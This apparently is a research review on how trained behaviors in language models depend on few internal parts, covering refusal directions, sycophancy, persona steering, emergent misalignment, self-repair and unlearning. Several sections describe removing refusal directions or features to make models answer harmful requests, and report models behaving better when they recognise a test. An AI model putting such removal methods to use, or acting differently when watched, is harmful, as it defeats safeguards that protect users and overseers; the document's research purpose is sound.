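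Refusal can withstand small random removals even if it doesn't depend on hubs, because a random part is unlikely to contain much of the signal. In a state with 4,096 entries, removing one random direction takes away on average 1/4,096 of the refusal component, or about 0.02 percent. Removing 1 percent would take about 41 random directions at right angles to each other. However, removing many random neurons did seem to weaken refusal in the audit by Eswar and colleagues.

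Hub-removal theory correctly predicts that targeted removal damages refusal far more than random removal does. But the theory's explanation doesn't apply here, because no giant component breaks up and there is no critical fraction to calculate. Whether the model still refuses depends on how much of one signal remains and whether developers have trained the model to keep refusing without it.

### One direction or several

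If refusal had many independent mechanisms, any one of them could fail without ending refusal, and the bottleneck account would be wrong. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence that there is more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues trained directions by gradient descent, instead of taking a difference of averages, to meet the same two tests: removing a direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also trained the directions so that removing them left the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

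They then looked for a cone, the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic directions in positive or zero amounts. In a refusal cone, every mixture should control refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five basic directions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models they tested. As the number of basic directions grew, though, more of the mixtures failed to stop refusals, especially in smaller models.

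A cone means that refusal depends on several directions rather than one, but it does not make refusal more robust. If the directions were backups for one another, removing one would change nothing, yet in these experiments removing a single direction was often enough to disable refusal. This would happen if refusal needed the combined strength of several signals, or if the directions acted in sequence, each depending on the one before. In either case, refusal can fail at more points when it depends on more directions.

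The basic directions can also affect one another. Removing one has no immediate effect on the strength of the others, because they are at right angles. But when Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, another became weaker in later layers, because the blocks in between respond to both. The researchers therefore trained directions under the stricter condition that removing either one should leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

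The researchers did find directions that met this condition. These are better evidence for separate mechanisms, but their effects were weaker. Each additional direction had less effect by itself, and even the first one in Gemma 2 2B had an attack success rate of only about 36 percent. Removing several together did more, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the standard refusal direction. So refusal in that model probably has some partly independent contributions. However, the search may have missed mechanisms that work differently, because the researchers trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which they had generated with the standard refusal direction.

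Other work suggests that one direction matters much more than the rest. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranked several refusal directions by importance and found that removing the others without the first was much less effective. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second made it refuse some of them but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and the third and fourth had no clear effect.

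### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when they cannot do what is asked or have too little information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, so they are related but clearly different.

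Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the strength rose, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models phrase refusals. In Gemma, removing the direction for a single category stopped at most 14 percent of the refusals in a test covering many categories, while removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81 percent. Removing the mixed direction stopped 70 percent in Llama-3 and 87 percent in Qwen, again more than removing any single-category direction, though one of those reached 74 percent in Qwen.

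Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories have a common core. A calculation shows how such a core could produce both results. Suppose each category's direction combines a shared part with a part unrelated to the others, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Removing one direction then removes only half of the shared signal. Averaging all 11 largely cancels the parts that differ, so removing the average removes about 92 percent of the shared signal. Adding a single category's direction can still cause refusals, because a researcher can add more of it until the shared part is strong enough.

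On this account, the low figures for single categories are partly a problem of measurement and do not show that the model has 11 separate mechanisms. The paper's results are not entirely consistent, however. It also reports that removing a direction for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, while between 30 and 50 percent of refusals in categories unrelated to safety survived. That collapse is hard to reconcile with Gemma's combined test, in which removing the same kind of direction stopped 1.8 percent of refusals.

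Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, distinguished safety refusals from other refusals more directly. They removed or added one, two, three or five directions at a time in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counted an attempt as successful only if the answer remained coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked about as well as five. Different methods of calculating that direction gave different results with similar effects, which is expected if a cone of directions controls refusal.

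The researchers then told the models to refuse everything and asked them harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals, partly because removing three or more made the Qwen model's answers incoherent. Each setting had only 50 questions and the two models are fairly small, but both showed the difference between the two kinds of refusal.

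A model that has lost its refusal direction can still decline when someone tells it to, so an instruction to refuse can evidently take effect without the signal that harmful requests produce. Llama-2 kept refusing when its system prompt contained safety guidelines, but this may have another cause, because Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction still suppressed refusals when they told the models to refuse harmful requests specifically. Their results indicate that removing the direction blocks the path from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it but leaves the ability to write a refusal intact.

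## Whether other trained behaviors rest on as few parts

Refusal might be unusual in having a bottleneck, or typical of behaviors that developers add late in training. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B and repeated some of the tests in other models. Its core comparison used 13 models.

The researchers' method treats each behavior as a choice between two kinds of first word. For example, an answer that opens with "No" probably corrects the user, and one that opens with "Yes" probably agrees. They measured the gap between the average scores that the model gives to the two kinds of word before it picks one. They then compared prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a claim is true. They ranked each neuron by multiplying how far its activation shifts the gap by how much that activation changes between the prompts. For each behavior, they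 set the top 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons to zero. In a separate test, they instead added a direction to the model's state.

| Behavior in Qwen3-4B | Change in the gap without the top 50 neurons | Effect of adding a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −64% | Not reported |
| Correcting a user's false claim | −80% | Not reported |
| Choosing English or Chinese | 0% | Switched the language |
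| Recalling facts | 0% | None |
| Reasoning step by step | 0% | None |
| Detecting mathematics | 0% | None |
| Calling a software tool | 0% | Not reported |
| Writing code | 0% | None |

Only the first two behaviors depended on the neurons that the method found. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the refusal gap by only 0.2 percent. Removing more neurons did not reveal a similar dependence in the other behaviors. For example, without the top 200 neurons for factual recall, the model lost at most one of 16 answers.

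A smaller gap doesn't always mean different behavior. When the researchers removed the 50 refusal neurons and gave the model 520 harmful requests, it complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. In 57 percent of cases, it replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. These neurons seem to control mainly how the model words a refusal. In other models, by contrast, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers.

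The paper also reports that removing 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test covered only the first 60 tokens of each answer, and it may have counted warnings as compliance.

### Agreeing with the user

Developers also try to train models out of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Removing 10 neurons from the small model Qwen3.5-2B cut the share of false claims it corrected from 51.5 percent to zero, on a test of 200 claims. But removing 20 neurons also made the model stand by its correct answers when a user challenged them, and it abandoned none of 30, compared with 11 before the removal.

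Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons make the model second-guess what has just been said. A simpler explanation is that removing them makes the model more likely to open with "Yes". When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the edited model agreed, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that France's capital is Paris. When a user asked whether it was sure of a correct answer, it said yes, it was absolutely sure. A single bias toward "Yes" could produce both the wrong opening in the first case and the right one in the second.

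In the paper's most practical result, doubling the activations of 10 neurons raised the correction rate from 52 to 88 percent in the small model and from 49 to 63 percent in Qwen3-4B. But every claim in this test was false, so a model that said "No" more often would also score higher. A matched test on true claims would show whether the models had become more accurate.

The number of neurons a behavior depends on also varies by model. Across nine models, removing the top 200 neurons for this behavior shrank the gap by 5 to 81 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap shrank by 30 percent, but the model still corrected all 16 false claims. Refusal also varied by model, and removing 50 neurons had no effect on the refusal gap in Gemma-2-9B.

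In SmolLM3-3B, 26 neurons ranked highly for more than one of three behaviors: correcting users, calling tools and writing code. These neurons resemble hubs, but removing all 26 changed none of the three behaviors. This suggests that neurons shared by several behaviors need not be bottlenecks. The evidence is weak, though, because removing even the top 200 neurons for correcting users had little effect in this model.

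### Choosing a reply language

Removing up to 200 neurons never made the model switch languages. However, adding one direction made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese on 99.1 percent of 580 English prompts. One direction can therefore easily override a behavior even when researchers have found no small set of neurons that the behavior depends on. Testing whether the model needs that direction to choose a language would require removing the direction.

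Adding a direction worked in only 3 of 19 models. Liu and colleagues attribute success to bilingual training, a moderate contribution from the last MLP block, and a behavior that one direction can represent. They proposed these conditions after seeing the results, and the third is hard to check without trying the intervention.

A follow-up paper, *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), lists language choice among the behaviors that a small number of MLP neurons control. This seems to contradict the failed removals, but the two findings could be compatible. The follow-up concerns steering, which means pushing a model's activations toward or away from a pattern, and a strong push on one neuron can have effects that removing it does not.

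### The assistant persona

Training also gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the internal states for each role. The main difference among these averages was how closely the role resembled the assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from a model's average state when it played other roles to its average state when it answered as itself.

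Steering models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Steering models toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character.

Steering every state by the same amount can be excessive, so the researchers also tried setting a floor. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted projection, the edited state is

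x′ = x + v × max(τ − v·x, 0)

With a floor of 5, a state with a projection of 3 gets 2 units of v added, while one with a projection of 6 is unchanged. Applying floors this way in two models cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the result might be somewhat worse on new ones. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors calibrated in English did not transfer to other languages.

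The floor prevents a signal from weakening, so the experiment shows that the signal helps keep answers harmless. But some harmful answers remained, and some roles far from the assistant were harmless too. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. One axis therefore cannot explain all of a model's good behavior.

### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

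Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a useful comparison with refusal because a small amount of training changes the model's behavior broadly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study this behavior in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after the fine-tuning, then steered with each one. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model toward this feature produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models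 away from it suppressed such answers.

The researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. That limit guards against obvious damage but not against a loss of knowledge or skill. The result also does not show that the misbehavior needs that one feature, because steering away from a feature can have effects that removing it would not.

A later study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that had become less active. Strengthening the one whose activity had fallen most brought both malicious and incoherent answers below 1 percent in every misaligned model. Yet many of the features that best restored good behavior had little effect when suppressed in the original model, so good behavior apparently doesn't depend on any one of them.

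*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar results in open-weight models. Strengthening one safety-related feature reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. But the features that best caused misbehavior did not always suppress it, and neither kind of steering made the models more coherent.

### Removal during and after training

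The timing of a removal can matter as much as its target. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has a small group of directions that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones even before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its states at every step. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

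After the removal, the model also no longer learned the narrow behavior in its training data. The removal may have left it unable to represent a bad adviser at all. In addition, the random control matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the model's activity lay along them.

Removing the same directions after fine-tuning cut the misalignment by only about 36 percent. The behavior seems to need them to form but can partly continue without them. By contrast, removing the refusal direction from a finished model often stops most refusals.

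Preventing the behavior from forming can also fail if training continues long enough. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking a chosen set of features worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with further training. The evidence suggested that it returned through directions outside the blocked set.

Different training data can produce different directions, too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data moves models in much the same direction mainly when the data have a similar format. Earlier studies had suggested that the similarity was more general. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77, but between those from bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04.

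They then removed each direction from the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28 percent. The insecure-code direction evidently also affected the model's behavior, perhaps because it overlaps with something that was suppressing the misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, so any account of which parts the effect depends on may apply to only a minority of models.

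### Signals of being tested

Models can also represent that they are being tested, and behave differently as a result. Anthropic reported experiments on suppressing these representations in its 2026 system card (a report on capabilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a commentary by savvyoverthinking, describes a similar increase in cooperation with misuse in Claude Opus 4.6.

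One explanation is that the models behave better when they recognize a test. Another is that the suppressed directions also help them recognize suspicious requests, which would explain why misuse changed more than deception did. In either case, the uneven effect suggests that these good behaviors do not all depend on the same part of the network.

### What predicts dependence on a few parts

A yes-or-no decision might need fewer parts than a graded skill such as mathematics. The results for refusal and correcting users fit this idea, but the choice between English and Chinese also has two options, and removing neurons did not affect it. The comparison also favors simple decisions, because perturbation probing measures only the first word of an answer and could easily miss a small set of neurons that a long calculation depends on.

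Liu and colleagues propose that a behavior depends on a few neurons when alignment training opposes a habit from pretraining, such as complying with every request. They also require the opposing signal to be concentrated in MLP blocks, which comes close to assuming the result. Their measure of the last layer's share of the signal accounted for 81 percent of the variation in how far removals reduced the refusal gap, but it doesn't explain why training put the signal there. No one has yet tested the proposal by predicting the outcome for a new behavior.

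Narrow training data may also make a behavior depend on few parts. Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad examples in a different format, which cut the resulting misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. This shows that the data affects how far misbehavior spreads, but they did not test whether narrower data makes the misbehavior depend on fewer parts.

The explanation with the most direct experimental support is that later training can use signals that already exist. Nadaf identified the persona directions before fine-tuning and showed that removing them prevented the broad change. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis already promoted helpful human roles, such as consultants, in models that had only been pretrained. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training and found that the weights that changed most did not include those of any of the 50 neurons they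 had identified. Training may have changed which signals reach those neurons, though the comparison could have missed many small changes to the neurons themselves.

An existing signal still does not reliably predict a bottleneck. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, later training built most of the refusal direction. To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to measure many candidate signals before alignment training, then check whether the behaviors with the strongest early signals are the ones that fail when they remove a few parts.

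## Backup parts and compensation after removal

Ablating part of a language model often changes how the remaining parts work. The ablation alters the input to every later block, and some of those blocks respond in ways that offset the loss, so part of the behavior survives. Researchers call this self-repair. The formulas for hub removal don't account for it, because they treat the surviving nodes as unchanged. Self-repair also complicates removal studies, because a part can look unimportant when other parts have compensated for its absence.

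*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example of this compensation. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, help copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they named backup name movers, contributed more to the right answer.

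McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the effect to normalization, which can magnify what remains after a large contribution is removed. Another part came from a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less once it is gone. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

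### How much the backup heads repair

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the GPT-2 example to measure how much of the repair comes from the backups. It used the answer margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. In the intact model the margin was 2.57, and the eight known backups directly contributed 0.57 to it. With the three main heads removed, the backups' contribution rose to 1.68 and the margin fell only to 2.29.

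The rise shows that the backups respond to the removal, but it doesn't prove that their response preserves the answer. To test this, the researchers removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which equals the backups' original contribution only by coincidence. Removing the main heads therefore lowers the margin by about 0.85 when the backups cannot respond and by 0.28 when they can. By this measure, the backups compensate for about two thirds of the loss.

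Blocking the backups removed a 1.11 increase in their direct contribution, but the margin fell by only about half that amount, probably because other parts compensated for the blocked backups. The comparison with random heads is noisy. Holding eight random heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, with an uncertainty of 0.37, so some random sets may have mattered about as much as the backups.

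Another test supports the idea that the heads back each other up. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In Geneformer, by contrast, the effects overlapped, so the combined damage was less than the sum.

Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find backups that nobody has yet identified. They ablate each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and calculate

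growth = effect with the main heads removed − effect with the main heads in place

Suppose that ablating one head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.6 after the main heads are removed. The head's effect grows by 0.5, which suggests that it is a backup. A head with an effect of 0.8 in both cases is more important, but its effect does not grow.

This score ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best standard method that examines only the intact model does so 67 percent of the time. The researchers then removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the main heads for depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. The success rate dropped to 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

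The 94 percent is less impressive than it looks, because researchers originally identified the backups by seeing which heads contributed more after an ablation, so a score based on growth after ablation should find them again. Results were weaker for other groups of heads. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

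Normalization plays a small part in the backups' growth. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization divisor at its value in the intact model, the known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth.

### The argument that nothing switches on

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant parts that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later parts already push against the main part while the model is intact, and that removing the main part relieves this opposition without activating anything. They say that an experimenter who looks only at what rises after the removal mistakes this relief for a new contribution.

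Researchers tested four open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights on judging whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons with a large effect on the verdict. Replacing the core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53 to 57 percent.

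Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core accounts for more than half of the verdict. But swapping in the partner's activations reverses the core's signal, which is a larger change than removing it. If the margin falls in proportion to the change, removing the signal would reduce the margin by about half as much as the swap does, or roughly 27 percent. That is still a large effect for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand.

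To study the steps between an intact signal and a reversed one, the researchers varied the signal continuously. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activation on a statement and its activation on the partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the statement's own. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation.

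Any ablation that sets the neuron to a fixed value v also has a dose, found by rearranging the formula:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m = 2. Mean ablation with v = 2 gives both statements a dose of 0, as an experimenter would want. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 2 × 2/(−2) = −2 and the false statement a dose of 2 × 2/2 = 2. Lower activation goes with false statements, so zero ablation adds a strong signal that pushes both verdicts toward "false", although the experimenter meant to remove a signal.

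Mean ablation can go wrong too, because the average over many texts may be far from the midpoint of a particular pair. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two of GPT-2's name movers and found a median close to zero for both, but for one of the heads, 40 percent of pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1.

### The dose law

The researchers then measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. They studied 81 directions, chosen because they raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity. Most of these directions are the outputs of single neurons. A direction's contribution E is the amount by which the margin falls when the researchers replace the direction's value with its value on the partner statement. The direction supports the right verdict if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative.

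For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A direction with a positive γ, which the researchers call a relay, passes on the core's signal. A direction with a negative γ, which they call a counterweight, works against the core, so its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

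One neuron in Mistral-7B-Instruct has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. The law gives these contributions:

| Dose λ | State of the core's signal | Contribution of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 |
| 0.5 | Half strength | −0.393 − 0.199 = −0.592 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.393 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.393 + 0.398 = 0.005 |

The measured values, averaged over true and false statements, were about −0.76 for the intact model and 0.04 for the reversed signal. Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution by about 0.4, which offsets some of the damage. Researchers running a removal study would count that rise as self-repair, although the neuron was already active before the removal and still pushes against the right verdict afterward, only less strongly.

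Of the 81 directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the rest of the model, because the researchers looked only at directions tied to words about truth. Most of the main counterweights responded the same way in versions of the models without chat training, so pretraining probably creates them.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points predicted the new doses better. The law is therefore a good but inexact approximation over this range, and it fails at larger doses because the response levels off.

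They also found that γ tends to be larger in magnitude when a direction's input weights align with the core's output. Before removing anything, researchers could use this alignment to guess which parts will compensate. However, it predicts only how directions rank by the magnitude of γ, not whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

### What would settle the disagreement

Both groups have studied the GPT-2 circuit. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of the name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the dose law, including five known backups, and all seven had a negative γ. By far the most negative value, −0.886, belonged to a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whichever word the model is about to predict. Its γ is nearly three times the total for the five backups. Much of the compensation they measured therefore comes from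 this one head suppressing the predicted word less.

The two accounts are more similar than their wording makes them appear. Gong and colleagues construct an ideal case to show that a backup can be invisible in an intact model. The backup contributes 1 − q, where the main signal q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. If q can also take values in between, this formula is the dose law with own = 1 and γ = −1. The backup's response to the main signal is already built into the intact model, even though the backup contributes nothing there.

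A straight line therefore rules out a backup that stays inactive until the main signal falls past a threshold, but not one that is dormant at full signal and responds in proportion to any drop. To tell them apart, someone could weaken the main signal by 10 percent. A proportional backup would produce 10 percent of its full response, while a backup with a threshold would stay inactive.

The evidence favors a proportional response in most of these heads. The five backups stayed close to their lines at half doses, and Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the main heads made the backups respond more strongly. But two other backups showed no clear response to the changing dose, and the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Gong and colleagues removed three heads entirely, including any output that doesn't depend on which name is correct, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only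 the part of the signal that distinguishes the two names, and only in two heads.

A decisive experiment would weaken all three main heads together in small steps, starting from the intact model, and measure each backup's contribution at every step. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be refuted for any part that had almost no coupling to the main heads in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They have tested the account on one true-or-false task and one GPT-2 circuit, and only conjecture that it extends to refusal.

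How researchers audit a model would depend on whether backup parts compensate in proportion to a change in the main signal or only once the change passes a threshold. If compensation is proportional, researchers can find the backups by changing the main signal slightly. If it depends on a threshold, they have to remove the main parts first and may miss backups that respond only to a removal they haven't tried.

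### Refusal features that stay silent

Refusal may also have hidden backups. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 861 harmful requests. For each request, they searched for a set of features whose removal made the model answer, and another model judged whether the answer was harmful. Removing these sets raised the attack success rate from about 8 to 70 percent in Llama and from about 0.5 to 33 percent in Gemma. The starting rates assume that the baseline figures in the paper are counts of requests.

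In Llama, 77 of the 110 features in these sets were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. When the researchers repeated the removal but left these inactive features in place, the number of requests with harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, so the inactive features could have mattered only if they became active after the other features were removed. Prakash and colleagues checked this in Llama by removing only the active features, and 74 percent of the inactive ones then became active. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. Because the random features were active, this control is stronger than removing features chosen at random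 from the whole dictionary.

It is less clear that the silent features are backup detectors of harm. About 97 percent of those that switched on in Llama did so at the first token, which marks the start of the text. Models of this type process text from left to right, so the state at that token cannot depend on the request that follows. A feature active there can affect refusal, because later tokens attend to the first one, but it cannot be responding to a harmful request. Removing many features may instead have disturbed the unusual state that models often have at the first token.

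In Gemma, the silent features became active at a wider range of positions, and some direct evidence links them to refusal. When the researchers forcibly activated these features and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation potentially harmful. At higher settings, it refused to answer. The same test did not make Llama describe harmless activities as harmful, but the word "no" appeared in some of its answers, which may be a weak sign of refusal.

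The results also cannot show whether backups have a threshold, because a signal that grows smoothly in the model can appear to switch on suddenly in an autoencoder's description. Researchers would need to measure the underlying state at several doses to tell the difference.

Prakash and colleagues found a second set of features that interact with the original ones. Llama seems to need both sets to refuse harmful requests. Removing only the second set produced harmful answers to 330 of 372 requests, switched off an average of 12 percent of the active original features, and cut the activity of the rest by 81 percent. If the two sets were backups for each other, Llama should have kept refusing after losing only one. In Gemma, removing the second set alone produced harmful answers to just eight requests.

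### Why redundancy may fail to protect

Backups protect a behavior best when they fail independently. If each of n parts fails with probability p, and the failure of one has no bearing on the others, then the probability that all of them fail is pⁿ. With three parts that each fail 10 percent of the time, it is

0.1³ = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If one cause is behind every failure, all three parts fail together 10 percent of the time, and the two extra parts add no protection.

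Even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk. Suppose each part still fails 10 percent of the time, but in 1 percent of cases a single event disables all three. Outside those cases, each part must fail about 9.1 percent of the time to keep its total at 10 percent. The probability that all three fail is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

This is more than ten times the figure for independent parts, and adding backups barely lowers it. With ten parts, independent failures would disable all of them once in ten billion cases, but the shared event would still disable them all once in a hundred.

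In the GPT-2 circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped, the main name movers and their backups both rely on earlier heads that direct attention away from the repeated name. Damage to those earlier heads could therefore weaken every name mover at once.

Refusal seems to have the same weakness. Many components write the refusal signal, but all along one direction, so removing that direction throughout a model often stops most refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, but these do not necessarily provide a backup, since removing just one of them was often enough. A jailbreak that disguises the harm in a request could also defeat many mechanisms at once if they all depend on the model recognizing that harm.

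The formula pⁿ also assumes that failures happen by chance, but someone who wants to disable refusal can choose what to remove. Prakash and colleagues got more harmful answers when they removed the silent features along with the active ones, so hidden backups protect a model only until someone finds them. Counting backups is therefore a poor way to judge a model's safety. A better test would be to disable each refusal mechanism separately and record which harmful requests get through. If the same requests get through each time, the mechanisms probably share a cause of failure, and having several adds little protection.

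## Unlearning: removing knowledge or only hiding it

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, so some developers try to remove the knowledge itself. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills, ideally without collateral damage, meaning the loss of other abilities.

Unlearning, like hub removal, is a form of targeted removal, so its side effects show how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the rest of the model. It also trains a new behavior, staying silent on a subject, which might depend on as few parts as refusal does.

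### Pushing internal states toward noise

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous but not directly usable as a weapon. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will change, and a random direction u of length 1 that stays fixed throughout. Training then penalizes the changing copy in two ways:

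forget loss = average of ‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the internal state at one layer of the copy being trained, h₀ is the frozen copy's state at that layer, c sets the size of the random pattern, and α sets how much the harmless text counts. The first term pulls the states for dangerous text toward a large random pattern that later layers cannot use. The second term keeps the states for harmless text close to the frozen copy's.

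The scores below are percentages before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on both tests of dangerous knowledge fell close to the level of random guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by one or two points. An older method tested on Zephyr-7B lowered the biology score only to 59.5 percent and cut the MMLU score to 44.7.

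The overall MMLU score changed little, but scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the dangerous questions. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up. The researchers had also prepared harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity for the retain loss, but they used Wikipedia text instead because training worked better when the harmless text was unlike the dangerous text and did not reteach the unwanted knowledge. This was an early sign that dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model.

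### Suppressing features and editing where facts are looked up

Researchers can also target knowledge more narrowly by using a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active on a dangerous subject, then reducing their activations while the model runs. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, did this in two small Gemma models. Suppressing a single biology feature made the model fail some of the WMDP biology questions, with very little effect on other subjects. Suppressing several features covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

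Setting the features to zero didn't work, and the researchers had to give them negative values. That is a form of steering, so the result is weaker evidence about where the knowledge is than a successful ablation would be.

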